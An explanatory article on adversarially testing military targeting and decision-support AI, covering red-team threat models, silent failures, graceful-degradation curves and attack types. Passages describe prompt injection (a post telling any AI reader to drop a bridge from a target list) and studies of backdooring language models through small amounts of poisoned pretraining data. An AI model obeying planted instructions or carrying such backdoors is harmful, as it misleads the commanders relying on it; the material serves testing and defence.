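# Adversarial testing of military AI for safe failure and manipulation alerts

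## Military decision-support AI and how it is tested

Adversarial testing means attacking a system before an enemy does, to learn how it fails. Armed forces now use decision-support AI to sort intelligence, rank targets and propose courses of action, so an enemy can gain a good deal by feeding it false information. Testers check whether the system degrades gracefully, meaning that its performance falls gradually as an attack gets stronger and any harm stays within stated limits. They also check whether it raises a manipulation alert, a warning that someone may have tampered with an input, a data source or the system itself.

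Most of the software at issue is decision support, which analyses information and recommends options to a human, who decides. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, sketches a targeting tool of this kind. An analyst asks it for targets in some area. The tool combines intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles at one site, and local residents' social media posts about odd military movements. It returns a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of the civilian damage a strike would cause. The analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and the tool matches available aircraft or launchers with munitions. When word comes that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already on station, and the tool offers a plan with a larger blast radius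 and a new damage estimate. The officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer weigh the added risk to civilians against the risk that the target escapes.

The enemy has some control over every input in this scenario. The intercepted voices belong to enemy commanders, the enemy can move or disguise its vehicles, and anyone can post online.

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and strikes targets with no further human step, whereas the targeting tool does not fire. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, leaves out software that only recommends targets. They think the omission rests on a flawed presumption that such software leaves human judgment intact. A person choosing from a ranked list can choose only the targets on it and, under time pressure,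 can do little to check how they got there.

A 2019 case gives some idea of how limited the human role can be. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson to describe a US raid in the Syrian village of Barisha. Image-recognition software from the Pentagon's Project Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men were killed and a third lost his right arm. The survivor says they were farm workers driving home, a claim the US military rejected. Nobody had tampered with the software, and a person gave the order, but on this account the software's detection began the chain of events.

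### The parts of a decision-support system

A *trained model* is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable settings. A computer, rather than a programmer, adjusts these settings over many examples until the function's outputs match the examples well enough. Maven's image models learned from thousands of hours of drone footage, according to Shabibi. Such a model contains no line of code that defines what a missile launcher looks like, so reviewers cannot tell from reading the program which pictures would fool it and have to test it with pictures instead.

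A *classifier* is a trained model that sorts inputs into fixed categories. Given part of a satellite image, it might return 0.91 for "launcher" and 0.06 for "lorry", and a threshold determines which scores count as detections. A high score is weak evidence for a label when the image is unlike anything in the training examples, even though the scores look like probabilities.

A *language model* learns from text to predict what comes next, and it repeats that prediction to produce summaries, answers and plans. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok all run on language models. These are foundation models, which Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, define as general-purpose models pretrained on large datasets and usable for many applications. Frontier models are the most advanced foundation models. A language model receives its instructions and the material it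 is given to read as a single sequence of text, a weakness that prompt injection attacks exploit.

A language model's training ends long before the newest intelligence arrives, such as the current day's intercepts. *Document retrieval* searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. The answer then depends on what the store contains and which passages the search ranks highest.

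An *agent* is a language model that can repeatedly call other programs, read their output and choose its next step. In the targeting tool, one agent might query the imagery database while another runs the blast calculation. A false entry that gets in early feeds into every later step, including the damage estimate the lawyer relies on.

### Military use in late 2026

The closest real counterpart to the targeting tool is the Maven Smart System, a platform that the US government owns and the company Palantir developed. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps, as Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, describes it. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) adds that Maven weighs the available forces, presents a commander with options, and takes questions in ordinary language. (GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for chatbots, is a different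 thing. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the version of ChatGPT there supports unclassified work such as planning, logistics and administration.)

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, including reserves. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. This probably leaves analysts with fewer separate systems to check a suspicious result against. Officials say the military uses Maven to process about 6 million pages of text a day, far more than any staff could reread to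 catch a planted document.

Accounts differ on how many targets AI generated for Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post account, based on unnamed sources, that Maven with Claude built in proposed "hundreds" of targets during planning, with coordinates and a ranking. The same article says US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They also link to the Post, and seem to have confused the targets proposed with the targets struck.

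Officials credit Maven with helping US forces to hit more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures measure speed, not how many entries on the target lists were wrong or how many a human rejected. In April, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed.

It is also hard to tell which language model was used. The March reports named Claude. *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) describes a sworn statement from June in which the AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited the Grok Gov model with the efficiency behind the 2,000 strikes. Stanley had reason to stress Grok's part, because he made the statement in a lawsuit over the turbines that power an xAI data centre, to argue that national security depended on the site. Both models may have been in use.

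It is also unclear when the Pentagon stopped using Claude. On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, the defence secretary gave the department six months to stop using the company's products. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in September that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" and that Maven's users now had ChatGPT and Grok. In early October, however, people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude had still been in use the week before, including for operations against Iran, and the Pentagon replied that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). No public information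 reconciles the sources' account with Michael's.

A test result applies only to the configuration the testers examined. If the language model is replaced, the old result no longer describes the system, even if the analyst's screen looks the same. Kane and Chaudhry therefore call the "test now, deploy forever" approach obsolete for models that keep changing.

### Developmental, operational and live-fire testing

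Test and evaluation is the formal military process of measuring whether a system works, before and after deployment. Its main forms developed around tanks, ships and aircraft, and are somewhat difficult to apply to software.

*Developmental testing* happens while engineers are still building the system. They check it against its specification under controlled conditions and fix the faults they find. For the targeting tool, they might run the image classifier on labelled pictures they had not used to train it, and count the launchers it missed.

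In *operational testing*, ordinary users work with the finished system under conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, so that the testers can find out whether a unit can do its job with it. In the United States, organisations independent of the developers run these tests. A tool that did well in development can still do badly at this stage. For example, the classifier might find 95 launchers in 100, but the analysts, who have forty seconds per entry, might never open the panel that lists the sources.

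The term *live-fire testing* originally referred to tests with physical weapons. Testers fire at a vehicle or its components with the munitions an enemy would use, to learn whether the vehicle and its crew would survive. They also fire weapons at realistic targets to measure how lethal the weapons are. For a decision-support system, the nearest equivalent to a munition is a hostile input. In an adversarial test, testers assume that some of the enemy's attacks will succeed and examine what happens next. Such a test can take place at any stage, in an engineer's laboratory or in a field exercise.

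### Red teams, threat models and access levels

In a test, the red team plays the enemy and the blue team defends. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for its opponent. In the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency took the idea into computer security in the 1980s.

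Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming of AI has narrowed to finding flaws in a model, when it should also examine everything around the model. Their criticism holds for the targeting tool. A team that attacks only the classifier will show it doctored images and count the errors. That count can overstate the danger, because a fooled classifier may do no harm if the intercepts contradict it and the false entry drops down the list. The count can also understate the danger, since a few dozen false posts may be able to steer the tool even if the classifier resists every doctored image. Testers therefore have to examine the AI together with its sensors, data feeds, interface and fallback mode, the simpler mode it reverts to when something is wrong. SABER, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, aims to do this wider kind of red teaming.

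A red team also needs to know which enemy it is playing. A *threat model* is a written statement of the adversary's goals, knowledge, access and resources, each of which rules some attacks in and others out. For the targeting tool, the adversary might be an enemy that wants a missile unit left off the list and knows that the tool draws on imagery, intercepts and public posts. It can reach social media and its own radios and vehicles, but not the classified network, and it has the resources for some decoys and a month of preparation.

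How a military AI should be tested depends on who the adversary is. In its dispute with Anthropic, the US government named the supplier as the danger. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that a federal appeals court accepted this in September. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, but the court thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Anthropic is contesting the ruling, and in August a California court threw out a parallel designation as retaliation for the company's public statements. Decoys and false posts would not test for a threat from the supplier, so testers would have to look for changes inside the model.

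In the threat model, the *access level* is how much the red team knows about the system. In a white-box test, the team knows everything, including the model's settings, code, training data and defences. In a gray-box test, it knows some of this, perhaps the type of model and the list of data feeds. In a black-box test, it can submit inputs and see outputs but doesn't know how the system works inside. In a hidden-box test, it can't submit inputs or see outputs directly, and works from what an outsider could observe, such as which decoys draw a strike.

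A real enemy of a classified tool probably knows more about it than a black-box tester would, because commercial relatives of the language models in Maven are on public sale and the enemy can practise attacks on them. White-box testing guards against this, since a system that withstands a team with full knowledge of it will usually withstand attackers who know less. However, a white-box team also finds weaknesses that no actual enemy could exploit. A claim that a tool "survived red teaming" is therefore not very informative without the testers' access level and the threat model.

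### The four outcomes of an attack trial

Each red-team attack has four possible outcomes, depending on whether it harms the system's output and whether the system raises an alert.

| | No alert | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Output unharmed** | The attack has no effect, and nobody learns of it | The attack has no effect, and the user learns of it |
| **Output harmed** | Silent failure | The user has a bad output and a reason to doubt it |

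Testers judge whether an attack harmed an output by comparing it with the output from the same scenario run without the attack. They decide beforehand what counts as harm, such as a real launcher falling out of the top ten or a school entering it. The clean run matters because these systems also make mistakes when no one is attacking them. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark, HalluLens, on which frontier models gave made-up answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from early 2025 and newer models may do better, but a tester without a baseline would mistake any such errors for effects of the attack.

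Silent failure is the worst of the four because it disables the safeguard that decision support relies on, a human decision-maker who can in principle catch errors. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it, a habit called automation bias, and a false entry with neat coordinates and a high confidence level gives them no reason to check. An alert lets the analyst hold the entry back, check the imagery by eye or switch to the fallback mode. Without one, the false target goes up the chain of command, and the enemy can use the same trick again.

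An undetected attack that does no harm is much less serious, but it still poses a risk because the enemy can keep probing unobserved until something works.

Testers have to record harm and alert together, for every single trial. Totals will not do. Suppose two tools each face 100 attacks, and in both cases 20 attacks harm the output and 20 set off an alert. In the first tool the alerts fall on exactly the 20 harmful attacks, so it has no silent failures. In the second they all fall on harmless attacks, so it has 20. A summary that gave "20 percent harmed, 20 percent detected" would describe both tools equally well. In general, if $h$ is the share of trials with harm and $a$ the share with an alert, the share $s$ of silent failures can lie anywhere in the range

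$$\max(0,\; h-a) \;\le\; s \;\le\; \min(h,\; 1-a).$$

With $h = a = 0.2$, that range runs from zero (no failure is silent) to 0.2 (every failure is silent). A tool could therefore raise an alert in 80 of 100 trials and still miss all 20 attacks that caused failures.

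## What counts as manipulating a system

Testers must decide what an alert should warn of before they can score it as right or wrong. The broadest candidate definition comes from the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study on testing AI for the US Air Force. The chapter defines "AI corruption" as any manipulation of a system's data, hardware or software, "deliberate or unintentional", that makes the system's results missing, inaccurate or misleading, degrades its use, or exposes hidden information from its training. This definition covers the effects of heavy fog as well as an enemy breaking into the server.

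The committee's definition is too broad for an alert, though it may suit a maintenance engineer, who has to keep the system working whatever the cause. Suppose fog hides a row of launchers from the targeting tool, and the tool raises a manipulation alert. The alert is correct by the committee's definition, but it sends the analyst looking for an enemy operation that doesn't exist, and after a few foggy weeks the analyst will probably stop reading alerts. The harm also follows a different pattern when an enemy causes it. An average error rate describes the damage from fog fairly well, since fog hides whatever happens to be under it, but it is less suited to an enemy who hides the one launcher that matters and repeats the method if it works.

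*Manipulation* means an adversary deliberately altering a system's inputs, data or model to change its output. This excludes several things that can look the same on an analyst's screen.

A system can be wrong without anyone having manipulated it. It may make an ordinary error, such as labelling a lorry a launcher on a clear day with no enemy activity, when nobody has changed anything. Conditions can also change without an adversary causing it. The National Academies committee gives the example of a model with no training data from below-freezing weather, which will be inaccurate in the cold, and adds that dirt on a sensor or an update to its software can also shift the inputs. A source can also be honestly mistaken, such as a resident who sees a crane under a tarpaulin and posts that it is a missile launcher. The resident chose to send the post but did not mean to mislead anyone.

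Jamming is harder to classify because it is hostile and deliberate. It hides a signal in noise to deprive the tool of usable information, whereas manipulation gives the tool wrong information. The loss of a signal is also usually easy to notice. But an enemy might jam the radar so that the tool has to rely on camera pictures of a field full of decoys, and testers should then count the jamming and the decoys as one manipulation. Fog, snow and jamming on its own still belong in a test of graceful degradation, but they shouldn't count as missed attacks when no manipulation alert appears.

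### Where attacks enter

*Evasion* alters an input during use so that a trained model misreads it. An image classifier computes its scores from the values of all the pixels, so an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which small changes would lower the score for "launcher" fastest. The National Academies committee cites an experiment in which researchers altered stop signs so that a classifier labeled them as speed-limit signs. A printed or painted pattern that has this effect is called an adversarial patch.

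*Data poisoning* corrupts the data a model learns from, perhaps years before anyone uses the model. The enemy gets another opportunity whenever engineers retrain the model on data from the field, because enemy actions affect what that data contains. Some researchers also use the term when an attacker plants documents in a retrieval store, but the model reads those documents during use rather than learning from them, so they are false inputs.

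A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and poisoning is one way to create it. In *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text in material that a language model reads. The model receives everything in one sequence and follows the planted text as an instruction. With *spoofed sensor data*, the attacker sends false signals to the sensor, for instance from a transmitter that imitates a command post. The model may then process the signal correctly even though it describes nothing real.

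| Attack | Where it enters | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Pictures, sounds or text during use | Control of the object or signal, and ideally a similar model to practise on |
| Data poisoning | Training data, at first or at an update | A way to get material into the training set |
| Backdoor | Training data or the finished model | The same, or access at the supplier, plus a trigger that will turn up in use |
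| Prompt injection | Documents, posts or messages | The ability to write something that the tool will collect |
| Spoofed sensor data | The sensor or its data link | Suitable transmitting equipment and some knowledge of the sensor |

None of these requires the attacker to break into a military network, but an intruder could do most of them more reliably from the inside. The committee regards ordinary hacking as the most likely route to the AI and ordinary cyber defence as the first protection.

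### Five cases

Suppose an enemy puts an inflatable tank in a field, and a classifier scores a picture of it 0.94 for "tank". An experienced analyst looking at the same picture agrees. The enemy has manipulated the system, because it put the decoy there to change what the tool reports. This is true even though armies used decoys long before AI, and even if the enemy doesn't know whether software or a person will look at the picture. The classifier did nothing wrong, since the picture does show what looks like a tank, and neither it nor the analyst could have discovered the trick from the picture alone. Marking the classifier down in a test would mean holding it to a higher standard than a trained person. However, the tool should have listed the tank as seen by a single sensor and asked for a second look by radar or a thermal camera.

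Now suppose the tank is real and carries a painted pattern. An analyst would see an oddly painted tank, but the classifier labels the image an empty field. This is also manipulation, and this time the model has failed. The image contained everything a person needs to recognise a tank, so the model should have detected it or at least abstained (declined to answer). In practice, people are unlikely to catch the error, because analysts check what the tool detects and rarely look at the thousands of frames in which it detects nothing.

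The third case is a planted post that falsely states that a missile unit has moved into a warehouse by the river. The enemy wrote it to change the tool's output, so it is manipulation. If a resident had written the same sentence after mistaking delivery lorries for missile carriers, it would have been an honest error. The text is identical in both cases, so the tool could not tell them apart by reading it. The tool should have presented the statement as a claim, named the source, compared it with the imagery, and avoided counting ten copies of one post as ten independent reports. A tool that only repeats what it retrieves is easy to manipulate. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative AI, cites an experiment called PoisonedRAG in which five planted documents per question gave the attacker a success rate above 90 percent.

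A post about lorries becomes a prompt injection if someone adds a line telling any AI that reads it to leave a certain bridge off the target list. The tool should keep to the task the analyst set, treat the line as evidence about whoever wrote it, and raise an alert. It can often detect this attack from the input alone, because people seldom address software in a post about lorries. But the presence of instructions does not prove manipulation. Intercepted enemy orders consist almost entirely of genuine instructions to enemy soldiers, and a tool that raised an alert at each one would be useless.

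In the last and most awkward case, the enemy gets hundreds of people to post accurate reports of real convoys in the north and makes sure that nobody posts about the south, where the missile unit is. The tool ranks the north first. This is manipulation because the enemy changed the mix of inputs in order to change the ranking. The definition doesn't require a falsehood, so the case counts even though every report is true and every government press office also selects its facts. If the same mix came from better phone coverage in the north, it would be a sampling problem. No single post reveals the scheme. The whole collection might, for example if hundreds of new accounts all posted within an hour, but the northern posts can't show what is missing from the south. The tool should have warned the analyst that its assessment of the south was based on almost no reports.

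Whether an input is a manipulation therefore depends on who produced it and why. The decoy, the false post and the flood of true posts don't contain that information. In a test, the red team has it because it planted the material, but the tool can't get it from the input. It is reasonable to require the tool to warn that a claim has a single unverified source, but not to detect an enemy's intentions.

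### RAND's experiments with patches, radar and sound

Researchers published thousands of papers on adversarial attacks between 2013 and 2020, often with little attention to whether anyone could carry them out in the field. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND study, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tried to find out how many of these attacks would work in a war. In their scenario, US forces search for one valuable enemy vehicle with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. Software combines the three sources, and people check each detection. The enemy wants to stay hidden and cannot get into the network, so it has to change something in the physical world.

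The researchers first measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the model. They trained a simple classifier on a standard set of small photographs, and it labelled 73 percent of new ones correctly. An attacker with a complete copy of the model cut this to 8 percent. An attacker who knew neither the design nor the training data, and had to practise on a stand-in model, cut it to 18 percent. Secrecy therefore preserved ten percentage points of accuracy. The study calls the second attacker black-box, but hidden-box would be more accurate because this attacker never submitted anything to the target. The result probably overstates the attacker's success, because the attacks altered every pixel of a digital file. The researchers also suspect that the stand-in closely resembled the original because the photographs were so uniform.

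For the physical test, the researchers drove a Jeep around a remote site with desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They fixed printed patches to the Jeep, laid others along its route, and ran the film through three detection models. The attacker had full knowledge of all three models. When the researchers added the patches digitally to the models' own test images, detection fell to nearly zero. In the real footage, the patches caused the models to mistake the Jeep for two objects at about 100 feet. The effect disappeared higher up because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers therefore estimate that hiding something from aircraft at realistic distances would take a patch the size of a football field, which is too large to use on anything that moves.

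The researchers add that a patch with a 99 percent success rate would still fail on one frame in a hundred. At 30 frames a second, the software would detect the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. They acknowledge that this calculation assumes errors in different frames are independent. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer. The models were also poorly suited to the task, since none had a category for Jeeps and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch.

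Metal corners appear as bright spots in radar images, so an enemy could try to hide a vehicle behind the glare of a cheap reflector, although the bright spot also attracts attention. In a simulation, placing reflectors on vehicles lowered a model's score for finding and identifying them from 57 to 32 out of 100. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the researchers retrained the model on images with reflectors, the score returned to 56.

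The sound experiments gave different results. Zhang and colleagues tried to defeat software that identifies speakers by voice, using recordings in Mandarin.

| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Calculated adversarial noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The crude methods worked best. Cutting the sampling rate by just 10 percent did serious damage, although people could not hear the difference. The comparison is a little unfair because the calculated noise was designed to fool transcription software, which it could do strikingly well. With the noise added, the software transcribed a recording of "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". But when the researchers sent such recordings over a real radio link, there was too much static for transcription to work at all, with or without the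 attack.

### Whether such attacks work outside the laboratory

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than the academic literature implies, because an enemy usually has cheaper and more effective methods. The National Academies committee took a similar view a year later. It found that existing research considered attacks requiring unimpeded access to the model, and judged these unlikely to be practical against fielded Air Force systems with normal protections. On this view, a test programme that spends its money on adversarial patches is preparing for attacks that fielded systems are unlikely to face.

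The committee's own chapter contains part of the reply. Attacks often transfer between models, so an enemy can develop one on a model it has and use it on a model it has never seen, as RAND's 18 percent result illustrates. An enemy can also rearrange the scene in front of the sensor, which requires no access to the model.

The RAND result is also too narrow to support the objection. It covers only hiding, mostly from a camera high overhead. The researchers left out decoys, partly for lack of time and resources and partly because their sponsor preferred it, and decoys are probably easier for an enemy than hiding. The existence of cheaper methods shouldn't reassure a defender if those methods also fool the software, as lower sampling rates did. Planted text also doesn't have to work despite distance, weather or a change of camera angle.

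Zhang and colleagues put much of their hope in combining sensors, since a painted pattern doesn't affect radar. They also acknowledge the limits of this approach, citing the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Two of its three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have been wrong. An enemy who knows which sensors a tool combines can try to cause the same kind of joint failure deliberately.

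The objection seems right about printed patterns on moving vehicles, at least for the AI models of 2022, so a red team with a limited budget should spend little of it on those patterns. The objection is not a reason to do less testing with decoys, altered signals or planted text.

### Poisoned training data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of samples, not a fixed percentage of its training text. Researchers had assumed an attacker needed to control a percentage, often 0.1 percent. For a large model that would be an impractical amount of text, so the model's size seemed to protect it. The study was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others.

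The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable settings). Larger models received proportionally more text, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to teach the model a simple backdoor, which was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured success by comparing the perplexity of outputs with and without the trigger. Perplexity is roughly how improbable each successive piece of text is, and a rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text.

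The backdoor did not take hold with 100 documents, but it did with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, with about the same effect. The backdoor's success therefore depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the text. The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model, training it further on a smaller set of examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely weakened a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests.

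The experiment left open several questions that affect how worrying this is. Gibberish is among the easier behaviours to plant, and a backdoor that quietly drops one kind of target from a list might need many more documents. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also didn't check whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant, although in one experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic's account of the work adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any document into the training set, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

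Two studies from 2026 take up the questions of inclusion and survival. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in the comment sections of websites would end up in a training set. They found comments on 3.4 percent of the pages in a large public web archive. When they substituted their own text for real comments in stored copies, 71.9 percent of it survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those pages then passed the filters that developers use to remove junk. Multiplied together, these give the chance for an average page:

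$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through, which is feasible with automated commenting. The true number could be higher, because the study counts every page with comments as open to the attacker even though moderators delete spam, or far lower if the attacker skipped pages without comments. The figure comes from a simulation in which nobody posted anything on a live site.

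Graf and colleagues also trained small models on planted text that favoured one company over a rival. The models learned the bias, but training them afterwards to follow instructions weakened it. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the effect, and one with 709 million kept under 15 percent.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned the pretraining text of three models, used clean post-training to turn each into an agent that operates a computer, and tested whether an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name would trigger the agent to run an attacker's command. The trigger worked on 13.1 percent of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9 percent in the middle one and 92.7 percent in the largest, which had 4 billion parameters. A prompt counted as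 a success if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model's rate was 10.5 percent.

An ordinary trigger is the more troubling kind for a military user, because it comes up in the user's own work. In a targeting tool, the trigger might be a place name or unit designation, which would appear in the intercepts without any further effort by the enemy.

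These rates required far more poisoned text than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1 percent of 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), or about 100 million, while the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used contained about 420,000. In the largest model, the attack still worked some of the time at 0.0005 percent, or about 500,000 tokens.

On clean inputs, the poisoned agents performed as well as the unpoisoned ones. General contamination behaves differently, as Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, show. They corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the training text with no particular target, and measured the relative rise $\Delta$ in perplexity on clean text. It followed approximately

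$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and on how long it has trained. Accidental junk in the data thus makes a model a little worse at everything, and an ordinary quality check has some chance of noticing. A backdoor leaves general quality alone, which is one reason why it can escape tests.

It isn't clear why post-training wore away the bias that Graf and colleagues planted but not the backdoor in the agents. Instruction training may constantly affect a model's general preferences but leave a triggered behaviour uncorrected if the trigger never appears in the training examples. The two groups also measured very different things, in models far smaller than those behind ChatGPT or Grok, so their results don't show whether a backdoor in one of those larger models would weaken or strengthen.

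## What it means to degrade gracefully

Testers can't tell from a single attack whether the targeting tool degrades gracefully, because both parts of the definition, a gradual loss of performance and a limit on harm, describe how the tool behaves across attacks of different strengths.

Let $p(s)$ be the share of cases the tool gets right at attack strength $s$, and let $h_k(s)$ be the share in which it makes an error of kind $k$, such as overlooking a launcher or listing a school. If testers measure at strengths $s_1 < s_2 < \dots < s_n$, the tool degrades gracefully when

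$$p(s_i) - p(s_{i+1}) \le d \quad \text{and} \quad h_k(s_i) \le L_k$$

for every step, every strength and every kind of error. Here $d$ is the largest drop allowed in one step and $L_k$ is the limit on errors of kind $k$. Someone has to choose these numbers before the test, or almost any curve could pass. Commanders and military lawyers are better placed than engineers to choose $L_k$, since it may amount to deciding how many schools on a target list are too many.

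The measure of an attack's strength depends on the type of attack. For a doctored picture, it could be the largest change allowed to any pixel, and for planted posts or decoys, it could be their number. Ten posts and ten decoys are not equally strong attacks, so each type needs its own curve. The money or days of preparation the enemy needs for an attack might serve as a rough common scale.

### Security evaluation curves

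A *security evaluation curve* plots performance against attack strength. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) illustrates it with two hypothetical classifiers. One is more accurate when nobody attacks, but its accuracy falls faster as attacks get stronger and ends up below the other's, so a buyer who compared only their accuracy without attacks might choose the wrong one. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) defines a classifier's security as the performance it may lose under potential attacks, and says designers should measure this before deployment.

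*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes how to measure a classifier's degradation under attack. The tester starts from a threat model, works out the best attack under its assumptions, and runs the classifier on data that includes the attack. The tester then repeats the exercise with more capable or better-informed attackers. Plotting performance against attacker capability gives one curve for each level of attacker knowledge. If the tester hasn't found the best attack, the measured curve makes the classifier look better than it is.

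Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured such curves for other researchers' published classifiers. They used a plot that *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed to replace measurements at a single strength. For each strength, it shows the share of cases in which some change up to that size produces a wrong answer. The table gives some of their results on a standard set of small photographs, converted from error rates. Strength is the largest change allowed to any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

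| Training method | Correct out of 100, change of 1 | Change of 4 | Change of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial (training on attacked pictures) | 62 | 32 | 8 |
| Robust loss (training that penalises vulnerability) | 57 | 43 | 27 |

Of the five methods in the study, adversarial training did best at the lowest attack strength, but at the highest it did worst of the four designed to resist attacks. A developer could therefore make either of the last two classifiers in the table look better by choosing the attack strength. Many studies don't report enough for readers to notice this. Of 22 papers on the subject from three leading conferences, 12 reported results at only one strength.

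Two other models in the study had curves that bent at about the strength their developers had trained them to resist. Risse and colleagues think this could be a sign of overfitting, meaning that training had moved some failures to just beyond that strength. A test of graceful degradation should therefore continue well past the strength the developer prepared for, and it would help if the developer didn't know which strengths would be measured.

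### Comparing two classifiers

Suppose classifiers A and B face the same 100 cases at four attack strengths.

| Attack strength | A correct | B correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 90 | 95 |
| 3 | 82 | 94 |
| 4 (full) | 70 | 60 |
| Mean | 84.25 | 86 |

B has the higher mean, but it loses 34 points between strengths 3 and 4, whereas A never loses more than 12 in one step. If the largest drop allowed were 15 points, only A would pass. Testers who stopped at strength 3 would have missed B's drop and thought B clearly better, with a mean of 94.7 against 89. Testers who find a drop this large should add measurements in between, because a steady decline can look like a sudden collapse when the strengths tested are far apart.

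At full strength, A abstains in 25 cases and gives a wrong answer in 5. B answers every case and gets 40 wrong. If a wrong answer does one unit of harm and an abstention does $c$ units, A's total harm is $5 + 25c$ and B's is 40, so A does less harm whenever

$$5 + 25c < 40, \quad \text{that is,} \quad c < 1.4.$$

A is therefore the better choice at full strength even if abstaining is as bad as being wrong.

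B is still the better classifier if the enemy can't get past strength 3, but the threat model has to support that assumption. An enemy who learns where B collapses also has a reason to develop an attack that strong. B's users would get little warning, since B loses only one point before the collapse, while A's users might notice its decline and start checking more entries by hand.

### Robustness, resilience and fail-safe design

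Several related terms often appear alongside graceful degradation, and a system can meet one standard while failing another.

A *robust* system loses little performance under attack. B is more robust than A up to attack strength 3 but degrades much less gracefully overall. A system can also be less robust but degrade more gracefully. For example, a classifier might lose performance under even a weak attack, but slowly and without serious harm.

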